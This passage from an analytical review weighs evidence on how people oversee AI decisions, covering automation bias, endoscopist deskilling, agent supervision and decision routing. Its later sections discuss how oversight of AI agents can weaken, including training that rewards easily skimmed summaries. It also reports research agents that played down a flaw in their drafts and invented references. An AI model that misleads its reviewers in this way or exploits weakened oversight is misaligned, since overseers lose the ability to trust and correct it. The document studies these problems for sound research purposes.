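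Short courses have had mixed results with students. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy course improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study in which a short course failed to reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. Both results can be true because a student may learn to ask better questions and still not recognise a wrong answer.

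### Errors that reviewers cannot see

In the consultants' task, a careful reader could find the error because the interview notes contained the missing details. Other errors can't be detected from what the reviewer sees. Suppose a faulty data feed attributes someone else's debts to a loan applicant, and the loan officer sees only the model's recommendation to refuse. A credit expert and an AI expert would both miss the mistake. To catch it, the bank would have to show officers the underlying records, let them speak to the applicant or have someone audit the feed.

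Some errors can be seen only across many cases. If a model wrongly refuses slightly more applicants from one region than from others, an officer who handles a few of them a month cannot notice the pattern, but an analyst with a year of decisions could find it quickly. Detecting such errors therefore requires someone with both statistical skill and access to the data.

Training reviewers to be more sceptical in general does not help when they cannot tell which of an AI's decisions are wrong, and it can make results worse. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions. If scepticism leads reviewers to reverse one decision in ten at random, accuracy falls to 82%, because most of the decisions they reverse were right. Training can help by teaching reviewers to recognise when they lack the information to judge and to pass those cases on, provided there is somebody to pass them to.

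### Is skill a product of the organisation?

Firms select the people who review AI output. BCG admits about 1% of applicants and screens them with exercises like those in the experiment, so the 84% accuracy of the consultants without AI partly reflects the firm's hiring. Across all three groups, consultants with shorter tenure were about 12 percentage points less likely to find the right answer, so the firm's accuracy would also depend on whom it assigned to the work.

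Skilled people also need time to use their skill. The entry for the physicians' trial on MedPath, a trial registry, lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives among the conditions that can worsen automation bias. This claim was part of the rationale for the trial, but the trial did not vary any of these conditions. Still, an expert with two minutes per case would plausibly check little more than a novice does.

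These points support the view that organisation matters most, but that view becomes true by definition if organisation includes everything an employer influences, such as hiring and training. A fair comparison has to treat skill as what the people in post can do, and design as how the organisation uses those same people. Hiring and training then count as ways of changing skill, while deciding which employee reviews which case, and for how long, counts as design.

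Even a well-designed arrangement needs people who can detect errors, as the contrast between birds and hotel reviews in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment suggests. Suppose the two invented loan officers' bank uses a common safeguard and sends every decision they are unsure about to a senior colleague. Each officer would have made six mistakes and would refer ten applications. Officer A's referrals would include five of the six mistakes, and officer B's only three. The bank would pay for the same amount of senior time in each case, and the senior colleague would still have to recognise the mistakes.

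## Whether early and prolonged use of AI improves judgement

A reviewer's skill can change once an organisation introduces AI. Nilssen argues for early adoption, assuming that reviewers improve because practice teaches them when to trust the AI. But "early adoption" can mean that a firm starts using AI before its rivals, an employee has used it for longer, or an employee uses it for more of their work.

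A bank that adopts AI before its rivals has more time to write rules and to record which decisions turned out well. A loan officer who has used a model for two years may have learned which applicants it assesses wrongly, provided someone tells them how the loans turned out. Using the model on more applications could speed up that learning, but leaves the officer with fewer loans to assess unaided. Early adoption, long experience and frequent use do not always occur together. A bank that adopted AI in 2022 may employ an officer who joined last month, and of two officers with equally long experience, one may use the model on every application and the other on one in ten.

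### What adoption figures count

The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. The share was 52.0% among large firms and 17.4% among small ones. The underlying surveys cover firms with at least ten employees and, as the OECD notes elsewhere, exclude financial services, so they don't measure AI use in banks.

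Other surveys give much higher figures. *More than just plug and play*, a study of British firms by Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), cites a survey by Yotzov and colleagues in which 70% of firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia reported using AI. Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI* describes a survey of 2,018 smaller firms in 12 countries. The researchers reached them through online platforms, which favours firms already comfortable with technology. Of the firms that used AI, 76% relied on basic tools for isolated functions.

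Surveys like these can count a firm as an adopter whether one employee uses a chatbot to draft emails or a model screens every loan application. Most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for less than two hours a week. Firms may also be unaware of AI use that employees hide to protect their reputations. An early adoption date is therefore weak evidence of how much practice anyone at the firm has had in judging AI output, and none of these figures measures whether decisions are correct.

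### Do early adopters do better?

Most research on early adopters measures productivity. A lender that approves loans twice as fast immediately looks more productive, but any defaults on those loans may not appear for years.

Even on productivity, the results vary. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) estimate that adopting AI raised output per worker by 4% in European firms. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, and firms had to invest in software, data or training to realise them fully. According to ITIF, a US think tank, Babina and colleagues found that firms whose share of AI workers grew faster by one standard deviation had 7.5 percentage points more growth in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) between 2018 and 2024. Yet in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, over 80% of firms reported no effect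 on productivity.

Babina and colleagues trace the gains to knowledge acquired by doing, which is the best support for the idea that a firm learns something lasting by starting early. However, going by workers' job descriptions, the gains came from jobs requiring AI skills, so the study does not show that loan officers or radiologists at these firms became better at judging AI advice.

American manufacturers that adopted AI did worse at first. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021 with records on tens of thousands of businesses. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A method meant to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of about 44%, but this estimate applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had AI expertise,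 and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical.

Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster on average. However, comparing only surviving firms makes starting early look safer than it was. If three of ten early adopters close and the other seven thrive, the comparison leaves out the three that closed.

At older plants, the abandonment of structured management practices that had previously worked can explain about half of the productivity loss. These practices resemble lean manufacturing, which relies on making problems visible and letting workers deal with exceptions as they arise. An organisation also needs such practices to notice wrong decisions, so an early adopter that drops them might lose reliability as well as output. The manufacturing data cannot confirm this because they do not record errors of judgement.

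Better-run firms may also adopt AI first, which would make adoption look more beneficial than it is. Coyle and colleagues followed 1,292 British firms and found that those with higher management scores in 2020 were more likely to be using AI in 2023. Monitoring practices, such as tracking targets and performance indicators, were the strongest predictor. The scores did not predict the use of robots or specialised software, which Coyle and colleagues take as a sign that the scores were not just measuring general quality. If firms that adopt AI already monitor performance more closely, that monitoring could explain any reliable decisions they later make with AI. Adopters also spent about four times as much as other firms on software and databases in 2021, although part of that gap may reflect their size.

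Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* summarises a field experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning with 515 startups. The experiment suggests that firms gain when teams learn where to reorganise work around AI, and that access to the tools is not enough. So how a firm uses AI probably matters more than when it starts, at least for business performance.

### How oversight habits change with experience

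Data on individual users come closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in), compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

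Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have shifted from approving every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but a rise in interruptions does not prove that users are paying closer attention. Users who approve everything automatically can stop a bad action only by interrupting it, whereas users who check every action can refuse a bad one before it starts, so they have less need to interrupt.

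Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it missing context in about 3% of turns. The data do not show how many mistakes they missed. People who disliked the tool probably stopped using it, as in Anthropic's data on longer-standing users of Claude.

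Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less was probably reasonable if the agent was making fewer mistakes. But interventions could also fall because staff had stopped checking its work, and a manager could not tell which had happened from the number of interventions alone.

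Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines knowledge of the task rather than experience with the tool, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People who seemed to be novices at the task achieved success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those who seemed to have at least intermediate expertise. Claude rated the expertise, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. If the pattern is real, prolonged use of AI could harm results by reducing the practice that builds and maintains that expertise.

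### Unaided performance after routine AI use

The best-known evidence of such harm comes from colonoscopy. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen, and used it only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of unaided examinations before and 22.4% after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

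The table compares these results with those of a Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The Norwegian rates are the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so rates are comparable only within each row.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
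|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Endoscopists may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on inspection times. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The fall in detection remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

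Chance could also have contributed. A centre with an unusually high detection rate in one period will tend to have a rate closer to average in the next, an effect called regression to the mean. The centre that started highest, at 39.7%, fell the most, by 12 percentage points.

Another reason for doubt is that AI is supposed to raise detection, yet the rate with AI was 25.3%, no better than the endoscopists had managed without it a few months earlier. Busier staff or different patients could explain this, because they would lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI lowered the endoscopists' unaided performance, which would also make AI look more useful than it is in trials that compare it with unaided work. Data from similar centres that had no AI during the same months would help to separate these explanations. *Augmentation or erosion?*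 therefore treats the Polish result as a signal that needs further research.

If AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may have lost concentration rather than skill. They each did an average of about 39 AI-assisted examinations in the period analysed, which seems too few to undo an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people become less motivated and less focused when they are used to having help. A reminder or a break may be enough to restore concentration, whereas a lost skill requires retraining.

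In Norway, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it, and after stopping. Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is compatible with a small loss of skill, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would miss a decline limited to those.

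The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI. When they no longer had it, they found about as many as they had before using it, after adjusting for differences between patients. By then they had also gained well over a year of ordinary practice, which could have hidden some harm from AI.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The harm may therefore fade once people stop using AI. A hospital that keeps its AI could still see the harm during an outage, because its staff, like the Polish endoscopists, would be working without a tool they still regularly use.

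People may even learn from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 commentary, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed endoscopists at one centre for three years after the centre introduced AI. Their unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who initially found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations improved faster in their unaided work, while weaker ones neither improved nor declined. Perhaps the stronger endoscopists were better able to work out why the AI had marked a spot they had missed. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and people can improve over three years for many other reasons.

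### Does oversight erode the ability to oversee?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails.

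Mitchell and colleagues consider the problem worse with AI agents. Developers cannot test every sequence of actions in advance, so someone has to supervise the agent as it works. The supervisor needs to know the subject, follow a long, fast stream of steps, and think carefully about each approval. But approving routine steps gives supervisors little practice in working problems out, and they lose track of what the agent is doing. They then rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

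The argument also includes a feedback loop. AI developers often train and evaluate their systems using people's approval. A tired overseer may approve a confident, easily skimmed summary without checking it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour similar summaries, which weakens the next overseer's checks further.

The individual steps have some support, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not show it operating in a deployed system. Some of their evidence concerns effort during a task, not lasting ability. For example, they cite measurements of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, which could mean only that the writers were working less hard at the time. Losing track of an agent's work is also a temporary problem that someone might fix by catching up. The colonoscopy studies address lasting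 loss more directly, but their results conflict.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Their reply gives good reason to doubt that people will adapt fast enough, but it does not show that abilities decline. The Claude Code data show that people do change how they supervise agents, but it is unknown whether their new habits catch more errors.

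Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to have staff regularly work without AI, and to rotate them between assisted and unassisted tasks. The Polish centres already did something similar, because they used AI only on some days, but unaided detection still fell. If AI caused the decline, working without it on some days was not enough to prevent that.

They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Unlike a count of approvals or interruptions, this test can distinguish an overseer who rarely intervenes because the agent performs well from one who has stopped checking. An organisation could repeat the test over months to learn whether its staff are getting better or worse at catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the results to judge employees'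 performance.

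## How dividing and ordering the work changes the result

An organisation can still choose who does which part of a decision and in what order, whatever prolonged use of AI does to people's skills. In most of the experiments so far, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Hospitals and companies have begun to test other arrangements.

### Four ways to divide a decision

Research on organisation design classifies these arrangements by whether the person and the AI do the same task or different ones, and whether they work in sequence or in parallel. In a sequence, only the last party's output directly determines the decision, whereas in parallel both outputs do. The table applies the four combinations to a small-business loan.

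| | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | The model recommends approval or refusal, then the officer decides whether to approve | The model and the officer each decide without seeing the other's answer, and a rule combines the two |
| Different tasks | The model works out the applicant's income and debts from bank records, then the officer uses the figures to decide | The model scores the records, the officer scores the interview, and the bank lends if both scores are high enough |

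Giving the person and the AI different tasks lets each do what it does best. Giving them the same task duplicates work, but their errors may cancel out, and when they disagree, the bank knows that one of them is wrong.

The order of work determines decision rights, meaning who may accept, reject or overrule whose output. When an officer and a model assess the same application in sequence, the one that goes last has the final decision. If they work in parallel, neither can overrule the other, and the decision right belongs to whoever wrote the rule for combining their answers or whoever settles disagreements.

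The order also determines which cases the last party sees. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 700 of whom would repay, and a model rejects 500 of the applicants before an officer reviews the rest. If 450 of the remaining 500 would repay, the model has rejected 250 good borrowers whom the officer never sees. Even if the officer judged every remaining case correctly, the bank would make only 750 correct decisions out of 1,000.

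This filter also limits what officers can learn. One in ten of the applicants they meet would default, compared with three in ten of all applicants, so they get less practice at recognising bad risks. They never meet the good borrowers whom the model refuses, so they cannot discover these mistakes. The bank could reduce the problem by sending officers a random sample of the refused applications.

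### Independent answers and a tiebreaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares having a person and an AI do the same task in sequence with having them do it in parallel. In the parallel arrangement, the two answer separately. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. This gives the same result as a majority vote of all three, but the organisation needs the second person only for disputed cases.

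For this comparison, Berger and colleagues re-analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They calculated how accurate the decisions would have been if people's unaided answers had gone through the tiebreaker procedure. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall.

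The tiebreaker arrangement makes better use of a good AI than the advice arrangement does, but it protects less against a bad one. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, tiebreakers rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time, while people who received its advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The tiebreaker arrangement raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the 10.4-point gain and 11.9-point loss stayed the same, the advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%.

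Beating the AI alone is harder. The final answer differs from the AI's only when both people reject it. If everyone's errors are independent and both people have the same accuracy, it follows from the paper's formula that there is synergy when

(*h* / (1 − *h*))² > *a* / (1 − *a*),

where *h* is each person's accuracy and *a* is the AI's. Two people who are each right 75% of the time could then improve on any AI that is right less than 90% of the time. Real errors overlap more than this. In the ten datasets, tiebreakers agreed with the AI more than half the time when it was wrong, and in some datasets the arrangement still did worse than the AI alone.

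It also uses more human labour than giving one person advice, because 22% to 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker. Some of the benefit may simply come from asking another person. A fairer test would also give a second opinion to people who work with AI advice.

### Whether the AI or the doctor goes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues kept the people and the AI the same and varied the order of the work. They asked 70 doctors to diagnose written cases with a system based on GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other group wrote their answers first, gave them to the AI and then revised them. In both groups, the AI also compared the two analyses and commented on where they differed.

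Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% for doctors who had not yet used it. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On final diagnoses and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first. Neither order did better than the AI alone, which averaged 87%.

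When the AI went second, its opinion was not really independent because it had already received the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, but in only 3% when it went first. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little information and may make a doctor overconfident. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answers. The doctor would not need to see the AI's analysis any earlier.

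### Sorting scans in the MASAI trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The large randomised MASAI trial tested a new arrangement in which an AI first scored each scan for risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two. The radiologists also used the AI to help them detect cancers. The AI's score determined how many radiologists read each scan, but the AI could not decide whether to call a woman back for more tests.

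*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for 105,915 women randomly assigned to this workflow or to the usual two radiologists. The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last round. The table also includes detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

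| | AI-supported workflow | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that the new workflow was non-inferior, meaning that it did not raise the rate of interval cancers by 20% or more. The rate was 0.88 times that of the usual workflow, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its aim. It did not show that interval cancers became less common. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a difference of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

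Sensitivity rose mainly because the new workflow found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and finding more of those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, since most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

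Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, almost entirely because of how the scans were sorted. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single reader, so 100 scans required about 110 readings instead of the 200 needed when every scan has two readers, a fall of 45%.

It is much less clear what improved detection. The trial tested the sorting and the detection help together, so the gain could come from either. To separate them, researchers would need one group with sorting but no detection help and another in which two radiologists read every scan with that help. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, adds that the trial compares two workflows and cannot establish synergy, because it did not measure the AI's performance alone.

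In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI and radiologists worked in parallel. Radiologists did not see the AI's results, and any scan that either the AI or a radiologist flagged went to a joint discussion. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and the AI detected 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. So two different arrangements did at least as well as two radiologists. By contrast, simply showing the AI's estimates to the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did not improve their average accuracy. Nobody has compared these three arrangements using the same scans and the same AI.

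### Supervising an AI agent at Alibaba

A radiologist looked at every scan in MASAI, but in customer service a person may step in only when an AI agent gets into difficulty. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied this arrangement in a field experiment with 647 workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In August 2024, the company randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an agent that answered standard enquiries, while still answering all other enquiries themselves. The other 345 answered every enquiry themselves. Supervisors took over a chat when a monitoring algorithm alerted them or when they saw a reason to.

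Standard enquiries made up only 5.8% of chats. With the agent, these chats became about 15% shorter, but customers' average rating fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week did not change significantly. On the other enquiries, which the AI did not handle, supervisors' ratings rose by 0.09 and supervisors switched to other chats less often, perhaps because the agent had freed some of their attention. Across all chats, service became about 3% faster with no significant change in quality.

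The next table compares chats that the agent started with similar chats that workers handled from beginning to end. Wang and colleagues report changes in duration as logarithms and read them directly as percentages. This is inaccurate for large changes, so the table gives the logarithms converted to percentages.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
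|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Alert: frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in before any alert | 12% | +10% | −3 points | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that workers can rescue a chat if they take over early, but often cannot once the customer is frustrated. Alerts about frustration tended to come late in the chat. Workers who took over after a frustration alert sent fewer messages than those who took over after an alert about a technical problem (about 8.9 compared with 10.0) and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that these workers gave up because they saw little chance of success.

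This explanation is plausible, but the company did not randomise when or why workers took over. The agent's chats in the second row all involved a frustrated customer, whereas the comparison chats were matched only for similar customers, workers and topics. Frustrated customers would probably have given lower ratings whoever served them. Workers may also have sent fewer messages because less was left to say when they took over. Alibaba could test the role of timing by randomly varying how early the algorithm sends its alerts.

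Customer ratings are also a poor measure of whether the agent made the right decisions. When nobody stepped in, customers came back no more often than usual, but they rated the service almost a point lower. They may have disliked dealing with an AI even when it solved their problem.

The experiment raises the question of whether supervision should be a separate job. Specialised supervisors might notice trouble sooner than people who also handle several other chats. But they would lose touch with ordinary enquiries, and the company might lose the improvement in its other chats. Wang and colleagues find neither arrangement clearly better, and the experiment did not include specialised supervisors.

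### Human checkpoints in AI-assisted research

An organisation can stop the work at fixed points until a person approves it, rather than wait for an alert. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested such checkpoints in social science. AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a research question, chose a method, analysed a dataset and drafted a paper. In one version, the agents worked without interruption and wrote their own code for the data and statistics. In the other, fixed programs did the calculations, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method and finally publication. The researcher approved the method before seeing the final results, so an attractive finding could not influence that choice.

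Three experts found critical failures, such as invented references or conclusions that the data did not support, in 72 of 100 uninterrupted runs and 16 of 100 runs with fixed programs and checkpoints. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the researcher spotted a serious flaw and refused publication. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but it means the other 84 runs did not necessarily produce good papers. Only 65 of the 100 runs with safeguards had a credible method for establishing cause and effect, up from 31 without them. At least 19 runs therefore lacked a credible method but did not count as failures, presumably because the researcher had stopped them.

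In one of these cases, the agents compared rural and urban residents to try to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. The two groups' trends already differed before the scheme began, so the comparison could not isolate its effect. The agents played this down in early drafts, but it became more prominent over several rounds of automated review. The researcher then refused to approve publication.

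A further 80 runs tested checkpoints and fixed programs separately, with 20 runs for each combination. The table gives the number that failed.

| | Checkpoints | No checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the AI | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Zhu and colleagues see signs that the two safeguards reinforce each other, but these numbers suggest that they partly overlap, perhaps because both catch some of the same problems. With checkpoints, there were five fewer failures in 20 runs when the AI wrote the code, but only three fewer when fixed programs did the calculations. The samples are too small to be sure of either interpretation. Across both rows, 13 of 40 runs failed with checkpoints and 21 of 40 without, a difference that could still be due to chance. The evidence for fixed programs is stronger, with 11 failures in 40 runs compared with 23 when the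 AI wrote the code.

Much of the improvement may therefore have come from moving a task from the AI to ordinary software, rather than from human judgement. The experiment also did not vary the skill of the person at the checkpoint. Someone who could not recognise a flawed method would presumably have approved more of the bad papers.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

Checkpoints take up a person's time on every project. Under confidence-based routing, the AI decides the cases in which its confidence is high and a person decides the rest. The improvement over the AI alone is

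share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases).

People can therefore be less accurate than the AI overall and still add something, provided they are better on the cases they receive.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested dividing work between people and an AI according to the AI's confidence. At Google DeepMind, they had both judge whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were factually accurate. The AI, which could use a search engine, judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable answers that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall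 accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. Routing also misses the errors the AI makes with high confidence. By their figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 were in sentences that no person would have checked.

A broader test found almost no benefit from routing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, assembled 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, fact-checking, understanding of long texts and detection of deception. They set rules for routing questions between people and AI on one part of the data and measured the results on another 952 questions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority vote of people recruited online was right on 49.9%.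 The best routing rule was right on 69.3%, or about four more questions than the model alone.

The gain was small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The rules still captured less than a twentieth of the 8.9 points that perfect routing would have gained. The bigger problem was identifying those questions, because the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, and on the deception questions its confidence predicted errors no better than chance. Xu and colleagues note that their study was too small to measure such a slight gain reliably and that experts might have added more. A stronger AI would probably also leave fewer errors for people to correct.

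Xu and colleagues also tried dividing questions into smaller tasks. For 191 questions on which the AI's confidence was low, GPT-5-mini split each one into about nine parts and gave people the parts it was least sure of. This helped with long texts and some factual questions but not with detecting deception. For the deception questions, the AI divided up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and no part covered whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. The pooled experiments linked divided work to better results, but a poor division can leave out the question that needs an answer.

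*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) used a fact-checking experiment to study whether people should see the AI's answer on the cases they receive. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send the uncertain ones to people along with its prediction, but showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of routing. People also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, so taking those cases away from them would lose little.

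Jain and colleagues got better results when they showed people less of the AI's output. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters were 69.3% accurate unaided and 73.3% accurate when they saw only the AI's search results and quotations from its sources. Raters who also saw the AI's verdict and reasoning were not significantly more accurate than unaided raters, because they followed the AI more often when it was wrong. When raters saw only the evidence and their answers were combined by majority vote, routing reached 91.3% accuracy overall.

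### Varying arrangement and skill together

Most of these studies changed the arrangement without varying people's skill. Berger and colleagues come closest to varying both. In five of their datasets, the same people had answered with and without AI advice, which let the researchers sort them into three groups by unaided accuracy. The table gives the advantage, in percentage points, of the tiebreaker arrangement over AI advice.

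| First person | Average | Low-performing tiebreaker | Middle-performing tiebreaker | High-performing tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performer | +8.0 | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middle performer | +3.2 | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| High performer | +1.9 | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

On average, the new arrangement helped everyone, and it helped the weakest performers most. But it did harm when the tiebreaker was a low performer. Low performers gained 18 points when a high-performing tiebreaker replaced a low-performing one, more than twice the average benefit of the arrangement. The organisation could get some of this improvement by giving disputed cases to its best performers, without hiring or training anyone.

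These figures probably exaggerate how much the tiebreaker's skill matters. Berger and colleagues used people's unaided answers both to rank them and to simulate the tiebreaks, so some of the high performers may just have been lucky. A real trial would rank people on one set of cases and test them on another. It would also show whether experts judge differently when they know a case is in dispute.

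Jain and colleagues found that the best arrangement can change as people improve. By a later round of their study, the raters' unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing still beat the AI alone, at 90.3%, but the search results and quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than having no help. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the raters who saw the evidence could have taken part in previous rounds.

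In the trial by Everett and colleagues, by contrast, doctors' years of experience made no significant difference to their scores, but the trial was small and years of experience are a rough measure of skill. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants watched a technician perform a simulated ultrasound scan. The technician worked without AI, with AI that had to be called on, or with AI that monitored the whole scan, and performed either well or poorly in each version. Because the participants only watched, the experiment can show how observers evaluate such work but not which combination produces better decisions.

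In ordinary work, the effects of skill and of how the work is arranged are even harder to separate, because people often choose how to use AI. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often handed over the work and copied the result. If an organisation found that people who divide up their tasks make fewer mistakes, the reason could be the division of work, their expertise or both.

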